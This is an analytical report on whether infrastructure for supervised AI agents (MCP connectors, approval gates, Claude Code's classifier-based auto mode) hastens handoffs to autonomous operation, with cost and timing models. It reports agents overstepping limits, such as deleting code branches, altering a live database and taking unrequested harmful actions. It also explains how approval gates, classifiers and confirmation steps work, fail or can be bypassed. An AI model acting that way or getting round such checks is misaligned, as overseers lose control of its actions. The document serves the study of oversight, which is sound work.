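# Whether today's AI infrastructure makes it easier to hand control to autonomous systems later

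## The claim and the equipment it is about

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence keep a person in charge of decisions. A model reads incoming material and makes a recommendation, and an employee accepts, changes or rejects it. This requires equipment around the model, including web forms or sensors that collect information, databases, connections to other software, and programs that pass material between them. Much of that equipment could also serve a system that acts without asking anyone. One worry in AI governance is that organisations installing AI to advise people may, intentionally or not, be paying in advance for AI that decides. Rules about when software may act alone may then have to come early to have any effect. If thousands of firms made the switch from advice to autonomous decisions, a large share of decisions could move away from people, which researchers discuss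 as gradual disempowerment.

### A refund desk and its parts

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product teams, lists refund approval among the jobs that suit AI, because it requires judgement and involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. Suppose a customer of an online shop fills in a refund form and attaches a photo of a cracked mug. Software fetches the order and the payment record. A language model compares the case with the shop's policy and drafts a decision to refund $18 without requiring a return. A clerk reads the draft and presses "approve", and the shop's software sends the money. In a supervised system like this one, a person makes or approves each consequential action. If the software sent the money without waiting for the clerk, it would be an autonomous system.

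| Part | At the refund desk | If the shop replaces the model | If the shop stops asking the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and input | Web form, photos, email inbox | Stays | Stays |
| Stored data | Orders, payments, refund policy, past decisions | Stays | Stays |
| Action interfaces | Connections that send money, update orders and send emails | Stay | Stay |
| Agent scaffolding | Software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and repeated steps | Stays, after new tests | Stays, perhaps with more automatic checks |
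| Model | The language model that drafts the decision | Changes | Can stay |
| Approval gate | The point where the software waits for the clerk | Stays | Goes, or covers only large refunds |

Input, data, action interfaces and scaffolding make up the installed base, the equipment that stays when the model changes.

An action interface lets software change something, not only read it. It is usually an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A payment company's API might accept a "refund" request with an order number and an amount, and the money moves without anyone logging in. OpenAI draws a similar line between data tools, which fetch context, and action tools, which update records or send messages. Some advisory systems have no tools, so the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands" (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026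 changes the rules*). A refund desk where the clerk retypes every approved refund into the payment system is further from autonomy than one where the clerk's click sends it, although customers would notice no difference.

The scaffolding turns a model into an AI agent by running a loop. It sends the model the case and a list of tools, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to the material and calls the model again, until the model gives an answer or the run reaches a limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and execute interactions, such as phone calls or online purchases, in open-ended environments. It counts memory and scaffolding as part of the agent, but reserves "agent infrastructure" for shared systems outside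 it. OpenAI's definition puts more stress on independence, but an agent can be fully supervised. The refund desk's agent, for example, cannot move any money until the clerk agrees.

OpenAI treats the model as the replaceable part. It advises developers to build a prototype with the most capable model, measure the results, and then try smaller models to see whether the results hold up. Developers who swap models have to rerun their tests and may have to reword the instructions, but they don't have to rebuild the order database or the payment connection.

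In software, a single line of code can create an approval gate. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of an agent that can cancel customers' orders. The tool's definition includes the line `needsApproval: true`, so when the model requests a cancellation, the software pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the request, then continues from where it stopped. If a developer deletes the line, every other part works as before. The developer can also keep the line but replace the human reviewer with code, because OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give the approval. Such a policy could be a few lines that approve every refund under $50. In the guide, OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds and other high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

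### The four premises

The change from supervised to autonomous operation of the same task is a handoff. The claim about installed equipment and handoffs has four premises:

1. Supervised and autonomous operation use largely the same installed base.
2. Installing it therefore brings the handoff forward.
3. A handoff, once made, is costly to undo.
4. So rules set at installation bind, while later ones mostly do not.

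A rule binds at a given time if it makes people act differently than they otherwise would. A rule that the shop must employ refund clerks does not bind while the shop wants clerks anyway. Premise 4 is the conclusion, but it can be true or false independently of the other premises, and the inferences marked "therefore" and "so" have gaps.

Premise 1, on shared equipment, can be true while premise 2, on timing, is false. Suppose the payment connection takes two weeks of a programmer's time, and the shop's insurer refuses to cover unsupervised refunds for three years. Supervised and unsupervised refunds use the same equipment, but installing it early doesn't bring the handoff forward, because the insurer is the obstacle. The timing can also change without shared equipment. A shop might scrap all its refund software at the handoff and still hand off sooner because managers could see from the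 clerks' records of the supervised years how rarely anyone overruled the model.

Premise 3, on how hard it is to undo a handoff, rests on changes in people and habits rather than on either of these. The clerks leave, refunds become too numerous for any staff to read, and customers come to expect their money in seconds. All of this could happen even if the shop handed control to software it had bought the day before. Premise 1 even counts somewhat against premise 3. If one line of code separates the two modes, the shop can put the line back as easily as it took it out, so anyone who uses the gate's small size to argue that the modes share equipment needs another reason why going back would be hard.

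The step to premise 4 is the least secure. If handoffs are hard to undo, rules need to be in place before the handoff, which could be years after the installation. A defender of the claim must also show that once the equipment is in place, nobody will later have to stop and ask for money or permission. That is plausible if the shop reaches autonomy by raising its limit for automatic refunds from $20 to $50 to $500 without a meeting about any of the increases. It is much less plausible in a business where a regulator has to approve the change. Early rules may also fail to bind if next year's manager can delete them. Premise 4 would then be right that late rules do little good, but early rules would do no better.

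### The Model Context Protocol

Since November 2024 developers have had a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its project compares to a USB-C port. With a common standard, connecting ten applications to fifty tools takes about 60 connectors, one for each application and each tool, instead of up to 500, one for each pair. Premise 1 would be weaker if every firm instead built its connections by hand for one model and one purpose.

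A tool's owner runs a small program called a server, and the AI application contains a client. The client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in plain words and the inputs it requires. At the refund desk, the list might include "look up order" and "issue refund". The application passes the list to the model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

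*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers these calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them automatically. It adds that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. In a standards document, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement. *Tools* uses "must" for checking inputs, controlling access and limiting the rate of calls, and it states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A connector built for a desk with a clerk will therefore work unchanged at a desk without one. Premise 1 holds almost exactly for connections of this kind.

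The protocol also extends to some machinery. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), describe a connector that lets people direct anything from robot dogs to industrial machines in ordinary language. It works with robots that already run on the Robot Operating System, a common software base for robots, without changes to their code.

A server can have its own gate, though. It can answer a call with a request for more input and finish the job only when the reply arrives. In the July 2026 release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said that this would let his firm's tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. Such a gate is part of the installed base, and it stays in place when the model or even the whole agent is replaced. It can be bypassed,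 because the reply comes back as an ordinary field in a message and the server relies on the client to have asked a person. Still, a firm can install limits along with the connections.

The maintainers mean these connections to last. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, explains that developers now get at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed, so that companies can build on the protocol with confidence. Connections still need some upkeep, and the maintainers admit that the July version required migration work from developers. Connections can also gain functions after a firm has installed them. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that servers can supply Claude models with written guidance for longer, multi-step work. The guidance updates with the server, and users don't have to install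 it separately.

### Vendor dependence and unused ability

The claim is distinct from a complaint about dependence on one vendor, though people sometimes confuse the two. Control can become easier to hand over while that dependence falls. Anthropic created MCP and then gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded together (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). The fund had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Claude and ChatGPT both work with the protocol, so a shop that builds on it can change its model supplier fairly easily and depends less on any one vendor. The shop can also plug in a more reliable model as soon as one comes out, which makes a handoff easier. Conversely, a shop could be stuck with one supplier for twenty years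 without handing over control of refunds, if a clerk approved every one.

The claim also differs from capability overhang, the observation that models are more able than their use shows. Overhang is about models rather than infrastructure. A shop may use a model only to draft emails when it could run the whole refund desk. How fast the shop could close that gap depends on what it has installed. If the model is already connected to the payment system, the shop could change a setting in an afternoon. Otherwise, it would have to build the connection first. A shop could also have the connection for years with a model that nobody would trust with money, and then there would be no overhang.

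### The spread of agent connections

MCP's stewards publish the best figures on how common these connections have become. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that the protocol's software development kits, the code libraries developers use to build servers and clients, were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. More than 4.5 billion of the 5 billion downloads since launch came in the past year.

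Downloads are a loose measure of installations because automated build systems can fetch the same library repeatedly. Lists of servers are a loose measure of use because many of the servers may be idle. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party count drawn mostly from the official registry, listed 78,140 servers on December 5, 2026. It found install counts for only 24,806 of them, and ten packages accounted for about 65% of those installs. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers when it donated the protocol in December 2025, but the two numbers don't give a growth rate because a listed server may not be active. Both counts may leave out servers that companies run privately.

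Figures on use are better evidence, though patchy. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, after more than doubling in August alone. It gives no absolute number for January, so the August total could still be small. It is also unclear how many of these calls did more than fetch information. The foundation's example is a request for help preparing for a meeting, for which the software checks a calendar and reads messages, emails and documents, and the foundation says full support in ChatGPT for tools that take actions is still arriving. At Railway, a software hosting company, the most common calls included deployments, which change a running system, and logs, which the agent only reads.

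Official surveys show a much slower spread, but they ask about AI in general. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The trade publication TechInformed, citing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. The share is higher when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives 18% of firms unweighted and 32% weighted. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares the 18% with another survey's employment-weighted estimate of 78%. Such surveys count a business that pays for a chatbot the same as one whose agent can issue refunds. Neither the surveys nor the download counts separate connections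 that wait for a person's approval from those that do not.

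## When a supervised system becomes an autonomous one

A handoff happens when a system is allowed to do more without asking. At the refund desk, a setting that sends refunds out before the clerk has seen them would be a handoff. A model that reads photos of cracked mugs more accurately would change what the system is able to do, and a connection to the payment company would change what it has access to. Either could make the system seem more independent, but neither would change what it may do without asking.

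A handoff has happened for a kind of action if people used to perform each such action or approve it in advance, and the software now takes these actions without advance approval for each one. The definition applies to each kind of action separately, so a shop can hand off refunds under $50 while a clerk still approves larger ones.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make similar distinctions in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is and which tools it has. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but does sums all day in the background with nobody watching has less access and more autonomy than an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

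*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of autonomy scales and other criteria for agents, reports that Morris and colleagues suggest agents will reach higher levels of autonomy as general capabilities progress. That forecast may be right, because firms are more willing to stop checking a model that rarely errs. But ability alone doesn't determine how autonomous a system is. A shop could let a bad model send refunds unchecked, even though it would lose money.

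### Scales for trains and for AI agents

Railways have long graded this kind of change. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, recognises four Grades of Automation (GoA), taken from an international standard for urban railways. Its *Goal-setting Principles* explain that reliance on staff falls as the system takes over more functions. *Automated Metros*, a trade article in Intelligent Transport, describes how work is divided at the higher grades.

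| Grade | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1, non-automated | Supervises the driver's speed and keeps trains apart | A driver accelerates, brakes, watches the track and handles the doors |
| GoA2, semi-automated | Also accelerates and brakes | A driver sets the train off, watches the track and the passengers, and deals with emergencies |
| GoA3, driverless | Also watches the track | An attendant on board looks after passengers getting on and off, and emergencies |
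| GoA4, unattended | Runs the whole train | Nobody needs to be on board |

The grades track the handoff of control one function at a time. At GoA2, the system already does the braking, but a driver still sits in the cab and can stop the train. A grade describes what a line can do, which may differ from what its operator does. Research for the Community of Metros, a benchmarking group of metro operators, found that some metros with GoA4 lines put attendants on every train for reasons other than driving.

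Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the role left to the user. Their example is an agent that a user asks to research the economic impact of generative AI:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The two agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
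- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for preferences. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take control directly.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent returns only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that the user has said requires approval.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

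*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internally built agents by risk, adopts these levels as its measure of autonomy. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

An agent can be given more control without moving up a level. At level 4, the user lists the actions that need approval. If the list covers every consequential action, a person approves each one and the system is supervised. If the user then removes "send refund" from the list, the agent can send refunds without approval, but it is still at level 4. The levels describe the general relationship between user and agent, so an agent's level may not reflect the handoff of a single action.

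Levels of autonomy are also hard to use in practice. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with AI coding agents. They first tried Feng's five levels, but pilot participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. On that scale, autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. If autonomy depends more on the developer than on the task, a product's default settings could matter a great deal, because many people never change them.

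### The Claude Code record

The best-documented handoff so far is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and a few come from outside testers.

Claude Code originally required approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as "purposefully conservative". Developers could loosen this requirement by telling the software not to ask again about certain commands, writing rules that allowed whole groups of commands, or starting a session with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turned the prompts off.

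Many Claude Code users relied more on automatic approval as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.

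Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching for trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions look more like steering than guarding against harm. The curve may also partly reflect who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have wanted more automation from the start.

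Better models don't seem to explain all of the growth in independence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, whereas gains from better models alone would have come in jumps.

On March 24, 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which software takes over the approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it worked at launch:

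1. File reads and searches run at once, because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because developers can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of the code.
2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go first to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block each one.
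3. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it round, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.
4. A quick first pass errs towards blocking. A slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person.

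Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, for example by deleting things nobody had asked it to delete, and the classifier missed 17% of them. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

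Auto mode opened to all users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported that day in *PSA* (2026) for the news site 9to5Mac. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it. On October 22, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its author checked against the software on November 12, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted runs with no person present still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use the settings for US health-privacy law.

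The mode went from an optional preview to the default in less than five months. Not every agent developer moved that fast. Hall notes that OpenAI at one point left its own automatic mode out of the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as an extra precaution.

Anthropic justified the new default mainly with an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

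### What the new default changed

The August switch changed a default value and replaced the person reviewing each action with a classifier. The agent kept the same tools, files and accounts, because the software controls approval and access separately. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* explains that the modes determine whether Claude asks before an action, while isolation measures such as the sandbox (a walled-off area for running commands) limit what the action can reach. Developers can return to manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab.

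Model capability mattered slightly, because auto mode doesn't support older models such as Opus 4.5. Auto mode also took some freedom away from the agent. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and it blocks the agent from sending a user's code or passwords to outside destinations. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

These restrictions mattered because many users had already stopped approving every command. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Most of those rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These developers had already chosen to hand over control, and moving to auto mode added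 a check where there had been none. For developers who still read each prompt and had never picked a default, control passed to the system with their first new session after August 14.

### Lost control or a better check

If the gate is meant to stop dangerous commands, the evidence strongly favours the classifier. In the experiment, it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Using both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

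The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at stake might have read more carefully. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in a blog post replying to Anthropic's that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation, especially about attackers who plant instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection in that test came from the models rather than the new check.

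One argument that people lost control is that the classifier can misjudge what they have agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user could say immediately whether they had, but the classifier has to guess. A person asked for approval can also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach.

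Control also moved to Anthropic, which writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, although users and administrators can add their own rules. Anthropic chose the new default and can switch auto mode off from its own servers. A flaw in the classifier would affect every user at once, whereas one developer's inattention doesn't make other developers less attentive.

Both descriptions can be true for different users. The typical user seems to have swapped a check that stopped little for one that stops much more. Users who reviewed every action carefully lost some oversight, and Anthropic said in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. Nobody has published a count of these users, but the testers suggest there weren't many.

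### Approving nearly everything

Anthropic reported in a March post that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in an August article that they approve 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped supervising. If a refund model is right 97% of the time, an excellent clerk will approve about 97% of its refunds. The better measure is whether users refuse bad actions more often than good ones.

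Users reject about 3% of all prompts, while testers in the experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so the approval step did some filtering. After 50 prompts, though, testers were approving about 95% of dangerous commands, close to the roughly 97% of all prompts that users approve. By then, an approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe. The comparison is approximate because the users and testers were different people.

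This decline is called approval fatigue, in which people who keep seeing the same kind of request stop paying attention to what they approve. It explains the fall from 17% to 5% but not why the rate started at only 17%. One likely reason is that the prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script it starts could do anything.

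In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk isn't enough to prevent this.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame design. Users have to pursue their own goal and check the agent at the same time, while the agent produces more material than they can read. They recommend steps that deliberately slow users down, screens that help people recover context, and rotation of reviewers. If they are right, a firm facing approval fatigue could fix its approval step instead of removing it.

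Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code writes before it starts work. The same people who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently do judge an agent's work when they see it in a form they can understand and their answer matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found a matching division of labour, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

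A person who approves nearly every action is still supervising if they can recognize a bad one and would refuse it. This requires time, information and the authority to refuse. Without these, the system is already making the decisions, even though the software still requires approval. That requirement may not be removed until much later, and removing it then changes less than it seems to.

### Hard cases

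When a carbon monoxide alarm sounds in a warehouse, everyone leaves. By the definition, no handoff has happened, because the alarm has no action interface. That seems right as long as the staff could stay if they had a reason, such as knowing that an engineer was testing the alarm. The same conclusion would be wrong for a refund clerk whose manager penalises every disagreement with the model. The clerk still presses the button but can't refuse, so the desk is effectively autonomous even though the model isn't connected to the refund system.

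A standing approval rule, such as a manager's "approve every refund under $50," approves actions in advance as a group. Since the definition requires approval of each action, the rule is a handoff for everything it covers. How much control the manager gives away depends on how well they could foresee the cases. Letting an agent run one particular test gives away very little control, while letting it run any Python program gives away nearly all of it. A permission set in advance may also not fit a later context, according to Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposed and 5 commercial permission systems, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

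When a person can only interrupt a system, its actions take effect unless the person steps in, so the system is autonomous for those actions. The driver of a GoA2 train has this role in braking, as does a developer watching Claude Code in auto mode. Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action. But a person can only intervene if there is time: a developer can stop a 40-minute job that is heading the wrong way, but not a command that deletes a database in a second. The person also has to be present, and some companies run their agents overnight. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, engineers review the finished work in the morning.

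### How far coding stands for other fields

Most of the evidence comes from coding because that is where agents are used most. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's public API, software engineering accounted for almost 50%, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each had no more than a few percent. The sample counts individual actions, which gives extra weight to work with many small steps, so coding's share of all agent projects may be lower. Claude Code is also spreading beyond programming. Anthropic found that writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of its sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

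Software is unusually easy to check after an agent has worked on it. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. Auto mode relies on this when it allows edits inside a project without a check. Anthropic says that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take significant effort, which could slow adoption. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can't simply revert a payment to a stranger, so it has reason to keep an approval step longer than a programmer does.

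Some coding work is hard to undo. Anthropic's incident log includes one agent that deleted branches of code on a shared server and another that tried to change a live database. Across all fields in the API sample, Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, but that average includes many trivial steps, and the model had access to only part of each customer's system.

Approval fatigue may carry over to other kinds of work more readily than trust does, because it comes from long runs of similar requests, which clerks face as much as programmers. But the numbers could differ a lot, because a refund is one complete decision that a clerk can understand, more like a plan than a line of code to run. When Wu and colleagues' developers said what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of their responses called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible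 effects. These requests are also specific to their work, since effects are much easier to reverse in software than in payments or medicine.

The October extension to other Claude apps will test auto mode on more varied work. Anthropic's published comparisons between people and the classifier cover only Claude Code.

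## What a handoff costs and how much is already paid

The handoff cost Claude Code's users almost nothing because they already had the agent, its tools and its access to their files, and Anthropic built the classifier once and shipped it to everyone. Few other handoffs are that cheap. A metro operator whose trains already accelerate and brake by themselves can still need hundreds of millions of euros to run them without drivers. If premise 1 is right, most of what a handoff requires has already been paid for as part of supervised use. If premise 2 is also right, the handoff will happen sooner as a result.

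### Seven parts of the cost

Handoff cost is what an organisation must spend, beyond its installed base, before it can make a handoff. The table splits this cost for the refund desk into seven parts, using invented figures in thousands of dollars. "From scratch" is what a shop would pay to go straight from clerks working unaided to refunds that nobody approves. "Already paid" is the part of that cost a shop has covered if it runs the supervised desk.

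| Part | What it includes | From scratch | Already paid | Still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and input | Web form, photo upload | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Data | Orders, written refund policy, past decisions | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Action interfaces | Payment connection, with spending limits | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Model and scaffolding | Model, tools, instructions, tests | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Checking | Fraud alerts, automatic refusals, audits of samples | 40 | 10 | 30 |
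| Legal permission and liability | Insurance, contracts, legal advice | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reorganised work | New jobs for clerks, an appeals desk, training | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **300** | **180** | **120** |

The supervised desk has paid for $160,000 of the $180,000 in the first four rows, so premise 1 holds well for the equipment. It has paid for only $20,000 of the $120,000 in the last three rows, which mostly cover things the clerk did or made unnecessary. Costs that continue after the handoff, such as refunds paid to fraudsters, aren't in the table because they count against the yearly benefit.

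The handoff needs no new sensors here because the model receives the same form and photo as the clerk. In other jobs the person sees, hears or remembers things that never pass through the software, and a system without that person needs new sensors or has to work without that information.

Selecting and cleaning records costs more than storing them. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG connected a purchased AI assistant to its own records of past software migrations. Competitors could buy the same assistant. KPMG's work was deciding which documents were worth giving to it, and a firm that does this for an AI adviser doesn't have to repeat it for an autonomous system.

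The supervised desk helps with checking because its records show which drafts the clerks overruled, and the shop can use those cases as a test. But the clerks' reading was the main check, and the shop has to replace it. The shop has made no progress towards legal permission, because nobody had to insure or defend an unsupervised refund.

Reorganising work can cost more than the technology. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturing for 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell at first after plants introduced AI and rose later, a pattern called a J-curve. It attributes the early losses to the costs of adjustment, based on direct evidence that plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports a similar dip and recovery in profits among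 large companies that had built AI deeply into their processes, though it found little effect on productivity. Neither study isolates handoffs, but a firm that removes an approval step has to make the same kinds of adjustment.

Castellacci argues that different types of AI need different scarce assets. Systems that predict from tables of data mainly need good data and specialists. Systems that interpret images or sound need cameras, sensors and engineers to install them. Systems that generate text or code are easy to start using, but they need managers who can redesign how people work. By that account, an office that has bought a language model has paid only the smaller part of the cost, while a railway still has most of its physical spending ahead.

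### From cost to timing

Premise 2 is about dates, so the cost has to be set against a benefit that grows as AI improves. Suppose the benefit of a handoff is B₀ today and doubles every T months. After t months it is

B(t) = B₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the organisation hands off as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost H, the date is

t = T × log₂(H/B₀)

where log₂ counts how many doublings it takes to get from B₀ to H. Now compare an organisation that must pay the full cost, H₀, with one whose installed base has cut the cost to H₁. Subtracting one date from the other removes B₀, and the handoff comes forward by

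T × log₂(H₀/H₁)

At the refund desk, let the benefit today be an invented $30,000. A shop starting from scratch needs it to grow tenfold, to $300,000, which takes 3.3 doublings. The shop with the supervised desk needs it to grow fourfold, to $120,000, which takes two. Installing the supervised desk has therefore brought the handoff forward by 1.3 doublings. How long that is depends on T:

| Share of cost already paid | Doublings saved | If T is 3.6 months | If T is two years |
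|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 60% (the refund desk) | 1.3 | 4.8 months | 2.6 years |
| 75% | 2 | 7 months | 4 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 2 years | 13 years |

The two values of T illustrate a fast and a slow case and are not measurements. The benefit to a firm may grow faster or slower than the abilities of the models it uses.

The faster AI improves, the less existing infrastructure affects when firms hand over control. In the fast case, even a tenfold cut in cost brings the handoff forward by only a year, so firms that had installed nothing would soon follow those that were ready. In the slow case, the same cut separates the two groups by more than six years, long enough for a legislature to notice and act.

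The table also shows that going from 90% of the cost paid to 99% brings the handoff forward as much as going from nothing to 90%. The fact that the two modes share nearly all their equipment therefore doesn't show that the handoff will come much sooner, because the date depends on the unpaid remainder, which is mostly checking, permission and reorganised work.

Small differences in equipment can still matter. A shop where the clerk retypes each approved refund into the payment system has not yet paid the $45,000 for the connection. That raises its remaining cost to $165,000 and shrinks its head start from 1.3 doublings to 0.9, which delays the handoff by 11 months in the slow case and by less than two months in the fast case.

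### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the benefit keeps doubling, but a refund desk can't save more than its clerks cost, plus whatever faster refunds are worth. If that ceiling is $200,000, the shop starting from scratch will never spend $300,000 on a handoff, while the shop with the supervised desk will spend $120,000. Whether the handoff happens at all then depends on the installed base, even if AI improves very fast. Premise 2 is strongest in this case, which probably describes many small tasks.

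The benefit may also jump instead of growing steadily. A shop may gain nothing from unsupervised refunds until one new model brings errors below some level, and then gain nearly the full benefit at once. If the benefit jumps from almost nothing to $1 million, both shops hand off at about the same time.

AI could also lower these costs, since agents increasingly write software and the first four rows of the refund table are largely software work. If AI cut those rows by 90%, the cost from scratch would fall to $138,000 and the supervised shop's remaining cost to $102,000. The shop's head start would shrink to 0.4 doublings, because much of what it had already paid for would be cheap for everyone.

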